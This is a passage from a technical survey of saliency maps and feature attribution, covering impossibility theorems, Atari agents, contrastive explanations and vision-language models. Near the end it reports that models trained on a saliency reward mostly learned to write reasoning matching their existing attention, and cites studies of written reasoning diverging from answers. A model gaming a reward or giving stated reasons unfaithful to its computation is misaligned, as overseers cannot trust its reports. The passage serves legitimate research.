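*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a positive attribution from SHAP or Integrated Gradients does not reliably mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and that an attribution of zero does not reliably mean that the feature has no effect. People often make both inferences.

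For example, suppose two models each take a single input x, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 2. Model A returns x/2. Model B's output rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1.5, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models return 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual input, so any complete method must give the input an attribution of 1 in both. But increasing x slightly from 2 raises A's output and lowers B's.

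The general theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a chosen distance of its current value. It has these assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete, and also linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The reference inputs lie at least partly outside the chosen neighbourhood. A black reference image normally does, and for SHAP one sufficiently different training example is enough.
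- The set of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and are made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Suppose the user has to decide from the attribution whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the rising models, and sensitivity is the lowest over all the falling ones. The theorem states that, for every decision rule:

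specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the attribution alone can improve on that trade-off. The proof extends the trick with models A and B. However a model behaves near the input, changing the function farther away can give the attribution any desired value.

The theorem covers the worst case, and training does not produce arbitrary functions. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that strong assumptions about the data or the training could make the methods reliable, so they also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to infer whether raising a feature would raise the network's output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the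 tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image result is weaker evidence than the others, because each feature was a single pixel, and people who use saliency maps rarely ask about one pixel.

A second reply is that completeness was not meant to answer this question. Integrated Gradients divides the difference between two scores among the input features, and the theorem does not show that this division is wrong. This is a fair defence of the method but not of how people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on overall survival.

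The theorem leaves several routes open. All the common methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, a user can run the model on altered inputs and look at the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n such runs can detect whether one feature matters with no false alarms and with a sensitivity of:

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

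Here δ is the largest change to the feature, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. They advise users to define the question before choosing a method that answers it directly.

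### Faults to expect before a robot is involved

In all these experiments the model received one picture, text or row of data, and its output did not affect the next input. Even so, deletion scores were affected by how unfamiliar the altered inputs were, some maps changed little after the network lost everything it had learned, and explanations made clean classifiers appear to rely on a tag. Wan and colleagues report that surveys still agree that the field lacks unified measures for explanations. A heat map for a robot arm may therefore show one of these faults for reasons unrelated to the arm. Running the same method on an image classifier built from the same vision network would help identify the cause. If the classifier's maps pass the tests and the robot policy's maps fail, the movement output, the extra inputs and the closed loop are plausible causes.

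## Saliency maps for game-playing agents

An agent that plays an Atari video game works much like an image classifier. It receives a picture of the screen and picks one of a few joystick moves, so researchers could apply classifier methods to it almost unchanged. But they train the agent by reinforcement learning, without labeling each picture with the correct move. The agent plays many times, receives a reward when, for example, it scores a point, and adjusts its network to collect more total reward. The reward for a good move may not come until many frames later.

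### Blurring the screen

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) developed a variant of occlusion because they considered the gradient maps in earlier work on such agents poor. Their agents' networks have two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor gives each move a score that determines how likely the agent is to choose it. The critic estimates how much reward the agent will collect from that point on.

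To test one location on the screen, they mix the picture I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The mask M is close to 1 at the tested location and fades towards 0 around it. Blurring the ball smears its pixels, so its position becomes uncertain. The importance of the location is half the squared change in the output:

S(actor) = ½ ‖u − u′‖²

S(critic) = ½ (V − V′)²

Here u is the list of the actor's scores, V is the critic's estimate, and u′ and V′ are their values for the blurred picture. If blurring the ball changes the scores for "left", "right" and "stay" from (2, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 2), the ball's importance to the actor is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Greydanus and colleagues tested every fifth pixel in each direction on an 80 × 80 screen, which takes 256 altered pictures per frame.

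They used the maps to explain how strong agents play. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they had assumed it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, and only the ball after the shot. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits the predictable opponent.

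The ball's saliency could also be low because the agent's network has a memory and the method blurs only the current frame. If earlier frames have already revealed the ball's path, blurring the ball now removes little information, even if the agent depends on the ball.

A test with a planted shortcut gives better evidence for the method. Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's most probable move, and trained agents to predict the expert's moves. Control agents saw random values in the same place. The two kinds of agent played indistinguishably, but their maps clearly differed in all three games, with the hint pixels salient for the agents that could use them. The test shows that the maps can reveal a strong dependence on a known region, but not that someone can read a strategy from them.

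### Which move the map explains

The actor formula adds up changes over all the moves, so a region can be salient because it affects moves that the agent did not choose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes the position much worse for White whatever the move, so earlier methods mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn leaves the value of the chosen move unchanged but makes a different bishop move more attractive, so the actor formula marks the pawn too.

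Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), starts from Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent expects if it makes move a in state s. SARFA turns the Q-values into proportions, in the way that a classifier turns class scores into probabilities, and measures how much the share P of the chosen move â falls when a part of the input is missing:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

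Puri and colleagues call this property specificity. If all Q-values fall equally, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0. For the second property, relevance, they compare the shares of the remaining moves among themselves. If D is the divergence between these shares before and after the removal, then:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

K is 1 when the relative standing of the other moves stays the same, and it approaches 0 as that standing changes. The final score S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low.

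Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, and the agent chooses the first. The table compares the actor formula, applied here to the Q-values, with SARFA and with the simple drop in the chosen move's Q-value. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses the last of these.

| Effect of removing a part | Actor formula | Drop in chosen Q-value | SARFA |
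|---|---|---|---|
| All Q-values fall by 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen move's falls by 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Only one other move's rises by 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 |

SARFA gives the first part no weight, as intended, but it reduces the weight of the third only modestly. It is also debatable whether a map should reduce that weight at all. In the chess position, someone who asks why the bishop did not go to the other square may need to see the pawn. SARFA instead emphasises what makes the chosen move good.

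Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles. Players solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA maps, 41% with maps made using Greydanus and colleagues' method, and 25% with maps made using Iyer and colleagues' method. The last two figures suggest that a map of the wrong pieces is worse than no map. But a map that marks the pieces involved in the correct move also hints at the solution, so the test measures how useful the map is to a player more than how faithful it is to Stockfish. The same applies to their second test, in which SARFA agreed best with three experts about which pieces mattered. Puri and colleagues also point out that SARFA only removes pieces, so it cannot show that a move depended on a square being empty.

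### From a salient region to a strategy

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers used such maps. Of 90 papers that cited the main methods, 11 drew conclusions about an agent's behaviour from saliency maps, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the salient region as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed a reason for the behaviour. Only three came with additional experimental evidence, and the explanation of the Pong agent's winning shot was not one of them.

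Some of the claims would be hard to test at all. One paper stated that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show this to be false. Others are testable but go well beyond the map. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks from a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, after which the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Maps of such agents highlight the tunnel, which invites the following inference:

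1. Altering the tunnel's pixels in this frame changes the agent's output.
2. Those pixels show a tunnel.
3. The agent has therefore learned to aim at tunnels.

The first two statements are about one frame, but the third is about every frame with a tunnel in it. To get from the first two to the third, we must assume that the output changed because the pixels show a tunnel, so that a tunnel elsewhere would have the same effect. Without this assumption, the map could equally well come from an agent that responds to a particular spot on the screen, or one that sends the ball wherever bricks are already missing. One of the surveyed papers speculated that its own agent did the latter.

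More blurring cannot establish the premise, because it changes the picture without changing the game. It creates a screen that the game would never produce and leaves the tunnel where it was. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game itself, using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The game's software then drew each altered screen. For a robot, the equivalent would be to move the red cup to the other side of the table instead of painting over it in the camera picture.

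### Changing the game

Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses of their own, formed by watching an agent play with its saliency maps.

One hypothesis drawn from saliency maps was that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels. Researchers tested it by shifting the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel with them. If the tunnel explained the saliency, the highlight should have moved with it and stayed about as strong. Instead, the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

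The second hypothesis was that an agent playing Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, uses the displayed score to guide its route. Saliency maps suggested this because the score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues manipulated the display in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, often because it died earlier. Yet the score's saliency changed over time almost as it did in the normal game, and the changes in reward and in saliency were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27 with maps that mask whole objects). The maps correctly indicated that the display affects the agent, but they could not show how the agent uses the score, because they were nearly the same whether it played well or badly.

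The third hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Maps made by masking whole objects showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. In maps made by blurring, closer enemies were somewhat more salient during normal play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else that varies during play, such as the stage of the game, may have caused the original pattern.

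None of the three hypotheses held up, but they are a small sample from one kind of agent and two games, and Atrey and colleagues did not test the 46 published claims individually. The first and third experiments measured saliency, not whether the agent steered the ball towards the tunnel or avoided enemies. The Breakout agent could therefore still be aiming at tunnels, although the saliency map is poor evidence that it is.

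Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. An example from Greydanus and colleagues fits this description. Their Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly, and the maps did not highlight the ghosts the player must avoid. This led them to check the reward settings, where they found a likely cause: the agents were not penalised when a ghost caught them.

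### Five methods on four games

The experiments by Atrey and colleagues leave open whether a better map would have supported better conclusions. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared occlusion, LIME, RISE, SARFA and the blurring method on agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. These agents output only Q-values, which combine how good the situation is with how good each move is in that situation. The Q-values for Pac-Man were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others, mostly because some situations offer more reward than others whatever the player does. Huber and colleagues therefore used two target scores: the Q-value of the chosen move, to represent the value of the situation, and the move's advantage, which is its Q-value minus that value.

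Huber and colleagues first randomised the networks layer by layer. Most methods passed this test, but the blurring method's maps changed little when the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the choice of move, was randomised. The maps became much more sensitive to that layer when Huber and colleagues measured the change for the chosen move alone, instead of summing the changes over all moves. This supports the criticism by Puri and colleagues without relying on anyone's view of which chess pieces matter.

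They then ran an insertion test on 1,000 states of each game, starting from a black screen or one of random noise. SARFA was best for the advantage on a black screen in three of the four games, while occlusion did very well for the Q-value. The difference is visible in the maps, where every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the displayed score, a good indicator of how the game is going but of little use in deciding whether to move left or right.

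The results depended heavily on the fill, as they had for image classifiers. In Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.7 for the advantage on a black screen, compared with 0.06 for a random ranking of pixels. On a noise screen it scored −0.74, worse than the random ranking's −0.22. When SARFA used blur to make its maps, it did well on the noise screen but only about as well as the random ranking on the black one. No method did well on everything, even though Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 parameter settings and chosen those that did best across both fills and both targets.

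### What people learn from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on the hint pixels. Before seeing saliency maps, 48% thought that this agent had the more robust strategy and 36% chose the other. After seeing the maps, 26% chose the agent that relied on the hint pixels and 58% chose the other. The maps helped, but this was a favourable case because the hint pixels were a row of dots with no role in the game, and anyone who saw them highlighted could guess that something was wrong.

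In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran a larger experiment with 124 people who had no training in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent repeatedly chooses which of four objects to attack. One group saw only the game. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw bars that divided the agent's expected reward into types, such as damage to enemy forts, and a fourth saw both maps and bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation provided to their group. At the end they described how the agent decides, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

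Only the group that saw both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw a given explanation with everyone who did not. The difference was significant for the bars (p = 0.012) but fell just short of significance for the maps (p = 0.086). People also tended to notice different things depending on which explanation they saw. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars, and of the 15 who noticed that it behaves differently when it is close to dying, 10 had seen the maps. How well people predicted the agent's next move varied greatly from one decision to another, and no group showed signs of improving with practice.

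The instructions may have influenced how participants read the maps. Saliency measures how the agent's output changes when its input is altered, but Anderson and colleagues described it to them as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This description is easy to grasp, but people readily infer intentions from a gaze.

Huber also led a user study, *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), which combined saliency maps with summaries of an agent's strategy and examined people's understanding, trust and satisfaction. The benchmark by Huber and colleagues cites it as an indication that simply showing people saliency maps may not be a suitable final explanation.

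### Saliency over the course of training

The early experiments used small networks, each trained from scratch on a single game, and most of the maps came from a few frames that the researchers chose. Later research has moved in several directions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of events or the whole policy. To explain the whole policy, 88 papers either train an agent whose rules people can read or fit a readable model, such as a decision tree, to an existing agent. A saliency map of one frame counts as an explanation of a single action, but most of the claims that Atrey and colleagues collected were about policies.

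Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how saliency maps change during training. At repeated points in training, they add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average over a fixed set of screens. They then plot each object's share of the total saliency as a curve. They call this share attention, although it comes from layer-wise relevance propagation and not from attention weights. Because the screens stay the same, a change in the curve must come from the network. An edge that a method marks in any network would add a constant amount.

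In agents trained on Breakout with each of four learning algorithms, saliency moved early in training from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before the agents' results improved noticeably. Later, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, but about 20% in those trained with the two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO.

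Beylier and colleagues then tested whether this difference mattered for play. When they changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the other agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent. The saliency shares therefore correctly indicated which agents depended on the bricks' appearance, but they did not show what the agents used the bricks for.

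A second experiment, which came closer to a claim about strategy, used a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward. Some of the agents' saliency still fell on that ball. The researchers put 20 agents through 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents most often went for the ball with the larger share of saliency, but they sometimes pursued the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change which ball they preferred. The researchers checked the inference from saliency to behaviour by observing behaviour, which most of the papers in Atrey and colleagues' survey had not done.

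In the third experiment, agents controlled a simulated human arm that pressed coloured buttons, using a camera image and signals from the arm's joints and muscles. When the buttons stayed in place, the agents relied mainly on the joint and muscle signals. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons significantly more saliency. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the first group had overfitted to the fixed positions, as a person might press a familiar switch without looking. This is plausible, but the second group also performed far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the groups differed in skill as well as in their need to see the buttons.

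The method requires someone to list and outline the relevant objects in advance, which limits what it can find. A Pong player has to judge how fast the ball is moving and how far it is from the paddle. Neither quantity can be read from the pixels of a single object, so the curves cannot show whether an agent relies on them.

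## When the output is generated text

An Atari agent chooses among a few joystick moves, whereas a vision-language model chooses every token of its answer from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. That answer has no single class score, so anyone who wants an attribution must first decide which number to explain.

### Three target scores for one answer

Suppose a picture shows a cup to the left of a plate. Someone asks "Where is the cup?" and the model writes "the cup is on the left". At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities as a classifier does. If each word is one token, the six probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.6. The target score could then be any of these:

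- One token's log-probability. For "left" this is log 0.6 = −0.51. An attribution for it explains why "left" was likely once the model had written "the cup is on the".
- The whole answer's log-probability, which is the sum over its tokens: log P(y) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | picture, question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). Here it is −1.01. An attribution for it also covers the choice to mention the cup and to write a full sentence.
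- The difference between this answer and another. If "right" had a probability of 0.3, the difference is log 0.6 − log 0.3 = 0.69. An attribution for it explains why the model wrote "left" and not "right".

Now remove two parts of the input in turn. Assume that erasing "Where" from the question lowers "left" to 0.2 and "right" to 0.1, and halves the joint probability of the first five words from about 0.6 to 0.3. Assume that covering the plate makes "left" and "right" equally likely, at 0.45 each, and leaves the earlier words alone. The target scores fall by these amounts:

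| Target score | Erasing "Where" | Covering the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "left" | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Log-probability of the whole answer | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| "Left" compared with "right" | 0 | 0.69 |

The word "Where" makes any statement of position more likely, so it dominates the explanation unless the target score is a comparison. Someone who suspects that the model confuses left and right needs the comparison, because explaining the other target scores would highlight a word unrelated to the suspected fault.

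Another problem is that the model may write something else when part of the picture is removed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, reject deletion tests for this reason: the word under study may vanish from the new answer, leaving nothing to compare. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, instead hold the answer fixed and measure the probability the model assigns to it after each removal. But the fixed text can hide the effect of a removal. With the cup covered, the model still receives the words "the cup is on the" and may give "left" a fair probability by guessing.

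### Words that owe little to the picture

The second "the" in the answer has a probability of 0.99 because of the word before it, and would probably be just as likely if the picture were blank. A faithful map for this word should therefore be almost empty, but stretching its colours to the full range would make its faint values look strong.

Some methods also produce large values for such words. In one caption that Li and colleagues examined, the full stop and the word "with" had stronger maps than the objects did. They had used a class activation map (CAM), which multiplies each patch's final vector F by the weights w that the output layer uses for the word, and keeps the positive results:

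A = max(F · w, 0)

Li and colleagues note that, in these models, Grad-CAM gives a word the same map each time it appears in an answer. When the picture comes before the text, the patch vectors stay the same while the model writes, because each position receives information only from earlier ones. Both occurrences of "the" in the answer about the cup therefore get identical maps. A more basic weakness of Grad-CAM is that its map shows which patches resemble the word, not necessarily which ones led to it, because the model computes its next word from the vector at the latest text position and not from the final patch vectors.

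A word for an object can be predictable too. When a caption had already mentioned a plate, the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate. Li and colleagues found that, across many pairs of words, more closely related words had more similar maps. The correlation between relatedness and the distance between maps was modest (−0.36, even for the most related pairs).

### Why this word and not another

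*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) studied the same problem in text-only models. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" or "walking" would have fit it equally well.

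Yin and Neubig therefore explain the difference between the predicted token y and an alternative z, which they call the foil. If q is the model's logit and xᵢ the embedding of word i, contrastive gradient times input is:

Sᵢ = xᵢ · ∇ᵢ [q(y) − q(z)]

Contrastive erasure removes word i and compares the two drops:

Sᵢ = [q(y) − q(y without i)] − [q(z) − q(z without i)]

If removing a word lowers the logits of both the predicted word "barking" and the alternative, or foil, "crying" by 2, the removed word scores 0 because the difference between the logits hasn't changed. If removing it lowers the logit of "barking" by 1 and raises that of "crying" by 1, it scores 2. The word "dog" counted in favour of "barking" when the foil was "crying", and "stop" did when the foil was "walking". A single prediction therefore has a separate explanation for each foil, and the user has to supply the foil.

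To test the method, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which a known word determines which form is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 types of sentence, contrastive attributions generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary attributions did, and the ordinary ones did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. The test assumes that the models rely on the deciding word, which is likely but not certain.

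They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, and collected 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. For erasure, the contrastive version raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. These gains were statistically significant but small, and when GPT-2's own prediction was wrong, students with contrastive explanations were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The students' opinion of the explanations improved much more, as they called 46.5% of the ordinary erasure explanations useful and 64.9% of the contrastive ones.

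### Subtracting what earlier words explain

Token Activation Map (TAM), the method of Li and colleagues, needs no foil. It assumes that the part of a word's map that resembles the maps of earlier words is interference, and removes it:

1. Compute a CAM for every word in the prompt and the answer.
2. Measure how strongly each earlier word is related to the current one, by applying the CAM formula to the text positions instead of the patches. Earlier copies of the same word count as unrelated.
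3. Average the earlier words' maps, weighted by these relations, to get an interference map E.
4. Find the scale s that makes sE as close as possible to the current map A, and keep the positive part of A − sE.
5. Remove isolated bright patches with a filter that gives most weight to the middle values in each block of 3 × 3 patches.

Suppose the map for "fork" has values of 4 on the fork, 3 on the plate and 0 on the table, and the interference map has values of 1, 3 and 0 in the same places. The best scale for the interference map is (4 × 1 + 3 × 3) / (1² + 3²) = 1.3. Subtracting the scaled map leaves 2.7 on the fork and −0.9 on the plate, and the negative value is set to 0.

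The result looks right but may not be faithful to the model. Forks often lie beside plates, so the model may have used the plate to recognise the fork. If it did, the subtraction deletes real evidence. For "the cup is on the left", TAM could weaken the cup in the map for "left" because the map for "cup" already highlights it, even though "left" depends on the cup's position.

Li and colleagues scored the maps by their overlap with outlines of the objects in each picture. On captions from the COCO dataset, overlap for object words in the model Qwen2-VL-2B rose from 21.2% with CAM to 27.4% with TAM. For function words, where they counted an empty map as correct, the score rose from 51.9% to 68.4%. They excluded prepositions from the function words because a word such as "on" describes location. An almost empty map scores very well on function words but badly on object words, so they combined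 the two scores into F1-IoU, which is low if either score is low.

Li and colleagues say plainly that these measures concern plausibility and not faithfulness. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, later ran deletion and insertion tests on a related model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using captions from the same dataset. They measured how probable the model's own caption remained, on a scale where a blank picture scores 0 and the intact one 100. The table sets their results for 30% of the pixels beside the overlap scores of Li and colleagues:

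| Method | Overlap, F1-IoU (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 30.1 | 78.3 | 28.0 |
| Attention rollout | 10.8 | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| AttnLRP | 16.7 | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| TAM | 39.1 | 73.3 | 45.2 |

TAM's maps overlap with the objects far better than any other method's, and AttnLRP's overlap poorly. Yet deleting the pixels TAM ranks highest damages the model's output much less than deleting those AttnLRP ranks highest. On insertion the two are nearly equal. The methods were tested on different models, and unfamiliar inputs can distort deletion scores, but the comparison is still a reason not to choose a method for text by how neatly it outlines the object.

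Similarity between patches and words also causes problems in document search. ColPali, which searches document pages, maps how closely the vectors of image patches match those of words. In *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, Zimmermann and Boussard (2025) found such maps "fragile and often misleading". They report that the maps highlight irrelevant patches, fail when the wording contains noise, and do not reflect the patches' true influence. This criticism concerns ColPali's maps, not TAM, but CAM also scores patches by how well they match a word.

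### Filtering heads and tokens

Other methods start from attention. *GLIMPSE*, from 2025, weights attention by gradients to make one map for a whole response, and Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, add up attention over all heads and layers to draw a map for each token of an answer about a chart. DEX-AR, from March 2026, uses only the gradients of attention and tries to discard whatever concerns the text:

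1. For each generated token and each layer, feed the layer's vector at the latest position straight into the output layer, as if the network ended there, and read off the token's logit.
2. Compute the gradient of this logit with respect to the layer's attention weights on patches and words.
3. For each head, take the largest gradient for any patch and the largest for any word. Weight the head by the first minus the second, or by 0 if the difference is negative.
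4. Add up the heads' gradients over the patches, using these weights, to get the token's map.
5. Weight each token in the same way, by comparing its largest patch gradient over all heads and layers with its largest word gradient, and add up the maps.

If a head's largest gradient is 0.5 for a patch and 0.2 for a word, its weight is the difference, 0.3. A head with 0.4 for a patch and 0.6 for a word gets no weight because the word's gradient is larger. Bousselham and colleagues use the largest gradient rather than the average so that a small object, such as a tennis ball, can count as much as the sky.

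The filter works without a list of function words, but it treats each word as depending on either the picture or the text. The word "left" may depend on both the picture and the earlier word "cup", since the picture alone does not show which object's position is being described. If the strongest text gradient exceeds the strongest patch gradient, the filter removes "left" from the map of the whole answer, however much the word depended on the picture.

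Bousselham and colleagues tested four models by replacing the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of pixels with the average colour. They compared the perplexity of a fixed correct answer before and after the replacement. Perplexity rises as the answer becomes less probable. On ImageNet photographs with the model BakLLaVA, DEX-AR scored 18.1, ahead of 13.5 for Integrated Gradients. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels instead, DEX-AR scored 2.5, but Integrated Gradients still scored 12.8, so its ranking barely separated important pixels from unimportant ones.

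The results for questions about pictures are much less clear. With the model LLaVA-1.5, DEX-AR scored 0.93, the same as a method by Chefer and colleagues, and raw attention came last at 0.88. By the paper's formula, a ranking whose removals changed nothing would score 0.9, so all the methods were close to having no measurable effect, possibly because many answers, such as "yes", are fairly probable without the picture.

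DEX-AR also overlapped better with object outlines than the older methods in most comparisons. The exception was the model PaliGemma, where 20.4% of the total intensity of DEX-AR's map fell on the objects, compared with 27.0% for Grad-CAM. To test the token filter, Bousselham and colleagues inserted object names into sentences of the form "I see a … as well as a …". Without any filter, 45% of the intensity fell where it should. Filtering heads raised this to 63%, and filtering tokens as well raised it to 95%. The filler in these sentences is always the same, so the filter had an easier task than in free conversation. Bousselham and colleagues criticise TAM for using patch vectors that do not change as the model writes, but they did not include it in their comparison.

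### Training on the map

Gong and colleagues used a saliency map to train a model. Their method, Saliency-R1, needs a map that takes almost no extra computation, so it counts only how much each image patch adds directly to a word's logit when attention carries information from the patch into the final vector. Because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the map traces the picture's influence through the reasoning to the answer by multiplying the attention from reasoning to patches by the attention from answer to reasoning.

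The training data contained 8,080 questions with a box that marks the part of the picture relevant to each. The reward for a map is:

alignment = saliency inside the box / saliency in the whole picture

The model writes several responses to a question, and training makes the ones with above-average reward more likely. Correct answers and formatting also earn a reward. Gong and colleagues argue that the saliency reward discourages the model from answering directly from the picture without using its reasoning, because little saliency would then flow through the reasoning. But the saliency reward is a ratio, so it does not change if every value in the map shrinks by the same factor. A weak flow therefore need not lower the reward.

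After training, 30.1% of the saliency fell inside the boxes, compared with 19.3% for the original model and 25.3% for one trained without the saliency reward. Training rewarded this quantity directly, so the increase shows that training worked but is little indication of whether the model now uses the right evidence. A better sign is that accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher than without the saliency reward. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, did not find the same benefit when they repeated the training with a newer model. Its average score on 25 benchmarks was 63.6 with the saliency reward and 63.5 without it.

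Berger and colleagues then looked at how a model earns such a reward. Their version rewards attention to whatever regions the model's reasoning mentions, and it reached an average of 64.3. Training shortened the model's responses from 230 to 150 tokens and made them refer to larger regions. To separate the change in text from the change in attention, they gave the same 200 pieces of reasoning to the model before and after training. In the two attention heads that determined the reward, the share of attention on the mentioned regions was 0.462 both times. Across all heads in that layer, it rose only from 0.612 to 0.621, so the model had mostly learned to write text that matched its existing attention.

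A map used as a reward is therefore weak evidence about the model trained on it. High overlap with the box is informative when the model was not trained to produce it. After such training, high overlap is expected even if the background still affects the answer by indirect routes that the map leaves out. Gong and colleagues cite earlier findings that indirect contributions are minor, but those findings do not cover a model trained to improve its direct contributions. Gong and colleagues also ran their deletion tests on a model without this training. Repeating the tests on the trained model would show whether the map still identifies the pixels that affect the answer. The same caution applies to *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which trains models to produce sharper maps and describes the results as more faithful.

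### Asking the model for its reasons

A model that generates text can also explain its answers in words. If asked why it answered "left", it might reply that the cup is to the left of the plate. This reply is a new output with its own target scores, and it may not describe the calculation that produced the first answer. Reasoning written before the answer is better evidence of how the model reached it, because the answer can depend on that reasoning. But the model can also use the picture directly, so its answer may bypass the reasoning.

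Gong and colleagues cite several studies that found inconsistencies between a model's written reasoning and its final answer, among them *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez and colleagues, 2025). The experiment by Berger and colleagues shows that training can bring a model's stated reasons into line with its attention by changing the reasons. Attention weights are a poor measure of influence, so the closer match does not show that the reasons became more accurate.

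A stated reason can express much more than a heat map. It can name a relation, such as "left of the plate", or an absence, such as there being no second cup, and people understand it without training. The advantage of an attribution is that it comes from the network's response to the actual input. Either can be plausible and wrong, and the same experiment can test both. Suppose a model answers "left" and its stated reason is that it compared the cup with the plate. Someone can move the plate to the other side of the cup and ask again. If the answer is still "left", the model may have relied on the cup's position in the picture rather than its position relative to the plate.

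## When the output is a movement

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, which can serve as a target score. Many robot policies return only joint angles or distances, without probabilities. Explaining one of their movements requires comparing it with the movement the policy would have made given a different input, and choosing how to measure the difference.

### What a policy returns

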